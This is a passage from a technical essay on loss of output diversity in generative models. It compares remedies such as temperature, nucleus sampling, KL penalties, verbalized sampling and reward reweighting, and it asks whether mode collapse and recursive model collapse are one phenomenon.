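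$$\frac{P(\text{lighthouse})}{P(\text{city})} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{\gamma} k^{\gamma - 1}$$

With $\gamma = 2$ and ten city stories, the odds of a lighthouse opening rise from 1.5 to 22.5, so 96% of stories open with a lighthouse. A temperature of 2 reduces the odds to their square root, 4.7, so 83% of stories still open with a lighthouse, above the original 60%.

The temperature reverses the power on the first factor but leaves part of the second factor in place. Sharpening whole answers makes an opening less likely if it leads to many different stories, since each story is rare. With 10,000 city stories, a temperature of 2 would leave odds of 150 to 1 against the city opening. Even with only ten city stories, restoring the original split would take a temperature of about 7.7, which would fill the rest of the text with nonsense.

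### Nucleus sampling and repetition penalties

Nucleus sampling was developed to address degenerate text, including loops and incoherence. But Sinha and colleagues list it, along with temperature scaling, among the common ways to mitigate collapse after RLHF. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) includes nucleus sampling in a table of methods for increasing diversity.

Nucleus sampling only removes tokens, so at a given temperature it can't make a narrow model more varied. If a model opens 97% of its stories with a lighthouse, a cutoff of 0.95 removes every other opening. Nucleus sampling might help indirectly by removing unlikely tokens, so that a higher temperature is safe.

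Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this by searching, for each method, for the temperature and cutoff that gave the most variety while keeping at least 80% of answers valid. Nucleus sampling reached a mean embedding distance of 0.25, the same as sampling with no cutoff. Keeping a fixed number of top tokens did somewhat better, at 0.33, although scores varied too much to rank the cutoffs with confidence. A filter that kept only tokens an AI judge had marked as leading to valid text did best, at 0.40, and they applied it to only the first two tokens. Good alternatives were therefore available, but token probabilities alone did not separate them from bad ones.

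The exception was naming a US state, a task with a short list of answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked every valid token above the invalid ones, so a cutoff set to the exact number of valid tokens at each step achieved full variety with no errors. This cutoff can't be set for a story, because nobody can know how many tokens are valid at each step.

The Olmo 3 comparison supports the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model with a nucleus cutoff of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6, and the post-trained models still lost most of the base model's variety.

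Judging from how they work, repetition penalties are even less suited to narrowing. A penalty starts afresh with each conversation, so it cannot discourage a lighthouse just because the previous 999 stories had one. The same objection applies to unlikelihood training, which Springer and colleagues, in their review of ways to preserve diversity, describe as a standard tool against "collapse-like behaviors". Shumailov and colleagues tested a repetition penalty directly against recursive degradation, and it did not stop their models from getting worse over the generations.

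### KL penalties and entropy bonuses

A KL penalty can preserve the reference policy's variety among equally rewarded answers, but it cannot bring back variety that the reference policy has already lost. By the time Olmo 3 Think reached reinforcement learning, it had about a third of the base model's variety left. Its developers used no KL penalty at that stage, but one would only have kept the model close to that narrow starting point.

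Stronger penalties preserved more correct solutions in d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments but made summaries less varied in Kirk and colleagues' work on RLHF.

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading out its probability and doesn't use a reference policy. At the optimum, equally rewarded texts become equally likely, even ones that were rare before. Because this applies to individual texts, an idea that can be written in many ways gets a larger share of the probability.

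Sinha and colleagues' grid experiment illustrates this. A policy could reach either of two goals with equal rewards, but 35 paths led to goal A and only 7 to goal B. With ordinary GRPO and an entropy bonus, the policy found both goals early in training but ended up reaching A nearly every time. Using all 42 paths equally often would have led to A 83% of the time, so the bonus itself favoured A. The policy reached A even more often than that, which fits the feedback in which common outcomes get more reinforcement. A language model could likewise earn an entropy bonus by telling the lighthouse story in many different words.

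### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues designed verbalized sampling for models that preference training has narrowed. It changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The idea is that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most likely reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

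They compared it with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. The first three rows show average semantic diversity across models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row shows how many of the valid answers appeared in 100 responses to questions such as "Name a US state".

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
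| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Share of valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |

The reported gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times is relative to asking for one answer at a time. Asking for a plain list gives about 60% to 95% of that gain, depending on the task. Human raters also found the verbalized answers the most varied, but for jokes those answers scored 3.01 out of 4, hardly more than the plain list's 2.93.

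An independent comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), was less favourable to verbalized sampling. With up to 100 answers per question, the original verbalized prompt covered 89% of the valid answers with Llama 8B and 78% with GPT-4o. A simple request for all possible answers covered 92% and 93%.

The stated probabilities may still be informative. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet for all US states with probabilities. These probabilities were much closer to how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text than the results of the other two prompts were. The result comes from a single question, so it is only weak evidence that the method recovers what a model learned in pretraining.

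Better evidence comes from Tülu 3 70B, a model with published checkpoints. With direct requests, its diversity score fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after DPO. Verbalized sampling kept it at about 15, two thirds of the base model's level. Springer and colleagues similarly found that asking instruction-tuned models for several different stories in one conversation increased variety but did not close the gap with the base models.

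Verbalized sampling usually reduces quality only slightly. The basic version lowered the quality of poems, though less so in larger models. Asking for more answers at once increased variety but reduced quality further. Factual accuracy did not fall, and the refusal rate for harmful requests fell only from 98.2% to 97.5%.

Verbalized sampling also improved synthetic training data. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, and a second model supplied the solutions. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on each set. Its average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 40.7% before fine-tuning. It fell to 34.5% with questions written one at a time, but rose to 42.1% with plain lists and 45.5% with verbalized sampling. More varied synthetic data therefore helped for one round of training, but the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through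 a chain of models.

### Changing what reward training reinforces

Several methods change reward training itself.

Inverse probability scaling, which Sinha and colleagues propose, divides an answer's reward by the share of the sampled group that gave the same answer. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, and 12 of 16 samples give one correct answer while the other 4 give a different correct answer, each copy of the common answer gets a reward of 1.33 and each copy of the rare one gets 4. Both answers total 16, so the common answer no longer gets extra reinforcement for being common.

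They tested it on HypoSpace, a set of problems that each have a known, finite list of valid answers. Compared with GRPO, it raised the share of those answers that the trained model found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for 3D structures and from 10% to 61% for Boolean programs. The method depends on recognising when two answers are the same, which is easy for a graph and much harder for a story. It also needs enough samples to estimate how common an answer is. With groups of four samples, the trained model found only 18% of the valid causal graphs.

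d'Aliberti and colleagues' method, Re:Max, instead stores one verified example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. A solution found once gets as much practice as one found a hundred times. This raised both accuracy and the variety of correct solutions at three model sizes. It requires extra training on the stored examples and can't preserve a solution that the model never finds.

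Distribution matching trains the model towards an explicit target distribution. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li and colleagues score a group of sampled answers and give each a target share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is its reward. They add a term to the GRPO loss that penalises the squared difference between these shares and the model's relative probabilities for the answers, adjusted for length. Sampled answers with equal rewards therefore get equal targets, but the method sets no target for answers outside the group.

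Their solution quality rose by about four points on optimisation problems given as text, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems given as images. Their accuracy on mathematics rose by 2.0%. These figures show that the method did not reduce quality, but they do not measure variety, so the claim that it prevents collapse is supported mainly by the method's design.

*Forty Shades of Blue* trains one model to play several numbered roles, with an instruction as simple as "You are role 3". During training, six roles answer the same prompt, and each answer can earn a bonus for its semantic distance from the most similar of the other five. An answer gets the bonus only if its quality score passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model, which prevents the model from earning it with irrelevant text. Separate penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages.

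When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. Its semantic diversity score was 0.48, against 0.27 for the strongest competing method. Its average accuracy on seven general tests was 10.3 points higher than the original model's. The training rewarded embedding distance, which is similar to what the diversity score measures, so some of the gain in that score is expected, but the count of shades does not have this problem. The variety comes from using different roles. Without a role, the model returns to its standard behaviour, so ordinary users benefit only if a developer builds the roles into the product.

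### Broader fine-tuning data and annotations

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied if the examples come from a sufficiently varied source, as in the survey experiment by Skobelev and colleagues. Fine-tuning Olmo 3's Think model on data from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, though some of that gain came with worse answers.

Springer and colleagues' annotated training preserved most of the story variety that standard SFT removes, even with narrow fine-tuning data. The model must see annotated documents during pretraining, so developers can't simply apply the method to a finished model.

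Fine-tuning with annotations may become more useful as models grow. Among the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models that Springer and colleagues tested, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. Larger models fine-tuned with annotations also wrote more varied stories.

### Why clean pretraining data does not prevent reward-driven narrowing

Keeping real data, adding new real data and filtering out synthetic text help against recursive degradation because they limit the errors that one model passes to the next. They may not help an assistant that always writes about lighthouses, because reward training can narrow a model's output even if the model has never seen machine-written text.

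A cleaner corpus can change the reference policy's odds between two answers, but not the factor by which a reward difference multiplies those odds. With a reward difference of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.01, the favoured answer ends up above 99.9% probability whether it started at 50% or 10%.

Some post-trained versions of Olmo 3 kept far more variety than others. All the versions share one base model's pretraining data, so differences in that data can't explain the gap.

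Removing synthetic text from the *fine-tuning* data is a different remedy. It could help a model like Olmo 3 Think, which was trained on answers from two other models, but only if the replacement data were more varied. Human-written examples that covered only five topics would still train a model to write about those topics.

### The remedies compared

In this table, "measured" means that an experiment tested the remedy on that failure, and "inferred" means that the result follows from how the remedy works.

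| Remedy | Mode dropping in GANs | Post-training diversity loss | Repetition loop | Recursive degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, unrolling and similar methods | Often helps (measured) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable to language models |
| Higher temperature | Not applicable | Limited gain before errors grow (measured) | Often helps (measured) | Unknown |
| Nucleus sampling | Not applicable | No gain over full sampling (measured) | Helps compared with greedy decoding (measured) | Removes rare material from the next dataset (inferred) |
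| Repetition penalty | Not applicable | No effect across separate answers (inferred) | Can help, but can damage text (measured) | Did not prevent it (measured) |
| KL penalty | Not applicable | Mixed results (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Entropy bonus | Not applicable | Failed in a small grid task (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Verbalized sampling | Not applicable | Helps, mostly by asking for a list (measured) | Unknown | Better data for one round (measured) |
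| Inverse scaling, replay, numbered roles | Not applicable | Helps (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Distribution matching | Not applicable | Better solutions (measured), more variety (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Broader fine-tuning data | Not applicable | Can help (measured) | Helps if the data contain little repetition (measured) | Helps if it adds new human data (inferred) |
| Real data in pretraining | Does not prevent it (measured) | Does not prevent it (measured) | Does not prevent it (measured) | Helps (measured) |

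The last row's result for GANs refers to their ordinary training data, since GANs that learn only from real images still omit modes.

### An order for diagnostic tests

For a language model, it makes sense to start with the cheapest test and to rule out decoding problems before blaming training.

1. **Inspect single texts for loops.** If a text repeats itself, generate it again at temperature 1 with no cutoff. A loop that disappears came largely from the decoding settings. One that persists points to the trained model, but still says nothing about variety across answers.

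2. **Compare many samples with the base model.** Use the same prompt and sampling settings for both models, and check that the base model is actually attempting the task. If $m_a$ of $m$ samples give answer $a$, an estimate of the collision probability is

   $$\hat{C} = \frac{\sum_a m_a(m_a - 1)}{m(m-1)}$$

Skobelev and colleagues use this formula for human survey answers. If 90 of an assistant's 100 stories are about a lighthouse and the other ten all differ, the estimate is 0.81. If the base model produces 20 kinds of story five times each, its estimate is 0.04, so two of the assistant's stories are about 20 times as likely to match. Where answers can be right or wrong, repeating the comparison with only the correct answers distinguishes a loss of correct alternatives from a loss of mistakes.

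3. **Compare the stages of training.** Run the same test on the checkpoints after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. A large drop after SFT points first to the fine-tuning data, and a drop after reward training points to the reward, the penalty or the training process. Outsiders usually can't run this test on commercial models, because developers seldom release the intermediate versions.

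4. **Compare model generations on fixed real data.** Set aside human-written data that no generation trains on, and measure both the average loss and the loss on rare kinds of text. If either rises from one generation to the next, train a second version of the latest model with real text in place of the synthetic text, keeping the amount of data and the method the same. Recursive degradation is the likely cause only if the second version does better.

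## The case for treating the failures as one

The failures need different remedies, but they could still be versions of one problem. The best argument for a shared name has three premises:

1. In every case, a model takes probability away from outcomes that should have kept it.
2. The symptoms overlap, so people often can't tell from the output which failure they are looking at.
3. One failure can cause another.

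If all this is true, separate names could keep researchers from noticing a common process.

### Does every failure take probability away?

Probabilities add up to 1, so a model that makes some outcomes too likely must make others too unlikely. The first premise is therefore true of any model that differs from its target, even one with too much variety. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B wrote more varied programs than people do, yet it must still have given some human solutions too little probability. Since the premise also holds for models with too much variety, it can't be what unites these failures.

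Text that is absent from the real data raises a similar problem. In the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, later models produced more text that was highly predictable, and also more that the first model would almost never have written. Both increases made the ordinary text in between less likely, so the premise holds. But the models spread into new text as well as narrowing, and "collapse" describes only the narrowing.

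A defender could narrow the premise to say that each failure concentrates probability on fewer outcomes. That claim has substance, but repetition loops don't fit it. GPT-2 Large looped in most of its texts under greedy decoding and almost never when it sampled from the same broad distribution. The defender might reply that the decoding method is part of the model, and that greedy decoding puts all the probability on one text. It does, but it does so whether or not the text contains a loop.

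Training can also produce narrowness without looping. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) describes a model trained on data without repetition. Under greedy decoding, it kept returning to a limited set of sentences, but it didn't get stuck in loops, and repeating a sentence did not make the next repeat more likely. Models trained on the original data did loop.

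Even recursive training does not narrow every feature of a model's text. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, followed GPT-2 and four other small models through eleven generations, each trained on 3,000 texts from the one before. By the last generation of GPT-2, connectives such as "however" were 126% more common and hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more common, while question marks had fallen by 92% and parentheses by 57%. The share of different words in each 100-word stretch rose by 10%. But the model's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13, so by that measure the text became more concentrated.

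Liu proposes that features disappear faster if they need more nested grammatical structure. Across the five models, this predicted the rate of decline better than rarity did, with a rank correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.23 for rarity. The evidence from GPT-2 alone is weak, because its correlation of 0.37 could be due to chance, and exclamation marks, which need no grammatical structure, fell by 99%. If Liu is right, the chance loss of rare outcomes is only one cause of recursive degradation.

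### Symptoms that look alike

The second premise has better support. During post-training, Olmo 3's answers became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning, and Liu's models used a wider range of words but stopped producing some kinds of sentence. This resemblance is more specific than a general lack of variety. It could reflect a shared cause, since both sets of models learned from model-written text, but the two studies measured different features, so this is only a possibility.

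*Context Collapse* extends the comparison to a single long answer. In its one example, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model begins sensibly on a word problem about the profit from renovating a house, then drifts into broken text about dice and a survey. The thesis says that this "mirrors" model collapse, but the link is an analogy. The thesis's theorems concern models that are repeatedly refitted to samples, and it derives no corresponding result for text generation, during which the model's parameters stay fixed.

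The mathematics also gives a reason to doubt that repetition loops and recursive training work the same way. When each generation learns from a finite sample, an outcome's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, and the outcome disappears by chance. In a repetition loop, by contrast, each copy of a sentence makes the next copy more likely.

### One failure leading to another

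Recursive training can produce repetition loops. In *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) repeatedly had GPT-2 write a short text and then train on it. In their published example, the model was repeating phrases about a software release by step 100, and the run ended in pure repetition at step 133. The model's loss on its own text approached zero while its loss on Wikipedia articles rose. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so greedy decoding can't explain the loops.

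Recursive training doesn't always end in repetitive loops. Liu's GPT-2 used a wider range of words within short stretches of text, which widespread loops would have prevented. Liu trained on thousands of texts at a time and sampled with a mild repetition penalty, whereas Herel and Mikolov updated the model after every text.

Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025), in *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, use both "mode collapse" and "model collapse" for successive steps in one system. They analysed a diffusion model simple enough to describe mathematically when the data have very many dimensions. Its network adds a scaled copy of its noisy input to a correction from a few hidden units, and a larger scale, $b$, makes the generated images more varied. In their main experiment, the network trained on inputs halfway between image and noise. After long training, their formula then gives

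$$b = \frac{2\Lambda}{1 + \Lambda}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the variance of the data averaged over all directions. Real images vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most, so $\Lambda$ is small. If it is 0.05, $b$ is only about 0.1.

The researchers trained this model on data with the same covariance as images of handwritten sevens, and its output had too little variance. They call this mode collapse and trace it to the architecture. They then trained a second model on the first one's output. The second model's output had even less variance and lost all meaningful structure, which they call model collapse.

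This is clear evidence for the third premise, although it covers only two generations of a very small network. It is also a good argument for keeping two names, because the first loss happened with no synthetic data. Giving the second model real data would remove the loss it inherited, but its own architecture would still reduce the variance. Cui and colleagues suggest fixing $b$ at a larger value instead of training it, which might help in both generations.

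Other links are plausible too. Olmo 3 Think may have inherited narrow answers from its two teachers, and OpenAI's faulty reward may have reached later models through their fine-tuning data. But a failure that causes another is still a separate failure, so the third premise is a reason to study them together, not to treat them as one.

### Selection as a shared mechanism

The strongest support for treating the failures as one is a case in which reward training and recursive training have the same mathematics. The image generator Midjourney shows a user four images for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from outputs that people preferred. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens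 when this process repeats.

In each round, the current model $p_t$ generates $K$ candidates. People choose candidate $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where $r$ is a reward that represents their preferences. The next model learns only from the chosen outputs. As $K$ grows, the sum in the denominator approaches $K$ times the average of $e^{r}$, so each round multiplies every outcome's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales the total to 1. After $t$ rounds,

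$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,r(x)}$$

The optimum of KL-penalised reward training is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$. This is identical to the distribution after $t$ rounds of selection if the first model is the reference policy and $\beta = 1/t$, so every extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty. In the earlier example, answer A starts with probability 0.8 and answer B with 0.2, but B earns 0.1 more reward. A's probability falls to 0.35 after 20 rounds and to 0.0002 after 100, the same values as at a $\beta$ of 0.05 and 0.01.

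Equally rewarded outcomes keep their relative proportions in both cases. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the chain converges to the first model's distribution restricted to the outcomes with the highest reward, if the first model gives those outcomes some probability. The variance of the *reward* always vanishes, but the outputs can stay varied if many different outputs share the top reward.

They also ran the loop on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, aeroplanes took over within ten rounds. A second reward favoured any image that a classifier could label confidently, whatever its category. The category shares still diverged, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others.

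### What the identity leaves out

The identity requires an unlimited number of candidates, a finite average of $e^{r}$, and new models that match the selected data exactly. Four candidates are enough for a similar effect. When reward differences are small, $K$ candidates produce about $(K-1)/K$ of the shift that unlimited candidates would produce in each round, or three quarters for $K = 4$.

The requirement of an exact match is more serious, because it excludes finite samples and model error, the usual causes of recursive degradation. If people have no preferences, $r$ is constant and $p_t = p_0$ for every $t$, so the identity implies no degradation without selection. Yet a bell curve repeatedly refitted to finite samples loses its variance even without selection. The identity therefore connects reward training to selection in a recursive loop, but not to the errors that degrade models when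 there is no selection.

A defender could answer that rare answers can go unsampled in RLVR too. The similarity is real but imperfect, because ordinary gradient training also favours correct answers that are already common, which resampling doesn't do.

The identity also assumes that preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses loops in which users' preferences change along with the model. In the limit of many candidates, the exponent becomes the sum of the rewards from each round. This is still equivalent to reward training with $\beta = 1/t$, but the reward is now an average that depends on what the earlier models produced.

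If a tenth of every training set comes from the original distribution, and each model matches its data exactly, every outcome keeps at least a tenth of its original probability. In the example, A settles at about 0.58 instead of vanishing. Ferbach and colleagues compare original data to the KL penalty in RLHF, and both do limit drift. But a weak KL penalty doesn't guarantee this minimum, and A fell to 0.0002 under one.

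Keeping a minimum share of real data doesn't prevent harmful selection from shaping the rest of the distribution. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested training loops in which attackers manipulated the selection of data, and found that adding a limited amount of real data was not an adequate defence.

### Selection without preferences

Selection can narrow a model even if nobody expresses a preference, as when a hospital keeps only the synthetic records most like those of its own patients. Qiao and colleagues' theory covers both this case and selection by human raters.

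Accumulating data does not prevent the loss, because the original data's share keeps shrinking. Batch $t$ makes up about $1/t$ of the accumulated data. If selection removes a fraction $\psi$ of the variance the batch would otherwise contribute, round $t$ multiplies the total variance by about $1 - \psi/t$. Over many rounds, the variance shrinks like $t^{-\psi}$. With $\psi = 0.5$, the total number of rounds must grow 100-fold for the variance to fall to a tenth, so the loss is fast at first and then very slow.

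They tested this with diffusion models, dividing the real images unevenly among ten organisations to use as references. On CIFAR-10, choosing the images closest to the average of the real references gave a recall of 0.35 after ten rounds, against 0.48 for random selection. A method that combined information from all ten organisations reached 0.58. But on photographs of faces, choosing images near the average did better than random selection, with 0.46 against 0.28. The researchers suggest that faces are similar enough for even a biased reference to be useful.

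Selection is therefore a shared cause of some cases of post-training diversity loss and recursive degradation. But the remedy depends on where the bias comes from. Developers can change a reward that encodes the wrong preference, whereas a hospital needs access to a wider range of real data.

### When a broad name does no harm

The main reply to the argument for unity is that a shared description of an outcome does not show a shared cause. By the identity, twenty rounds of ideal selection and one ideal run of reward training with a $\beta$ of 0.05 produce the same distribution, so no test of the final model's output could tell them apart. But adding original data to each round of selection would have limited the narrowing, while the reward training had no rounds to add it to.

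Using one term for all these failures is harmless when the next step doesn't depend on the cause. Researchers can count the different stories a model writes in the same way whether SFT, a reward or training on earlier models' output made them alike. A user who reports that an assistant has "collapsed" because it keeps writing about lighthouses also gives its developers useful information, even without knowing how they trained it.

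Using the two terms interchangeably is also harmless when a paper defines the failure precisely. Qiao and colleagues mostly write "model collapse" but twice switch to "mode collapse", and readers can still follow the argument because the theorems state which quantity shrinks and which selection rule makes it shrink. The same switch in a bug report could lead a developer to check the pretraining data for machine-written text when the fault is in the reward.
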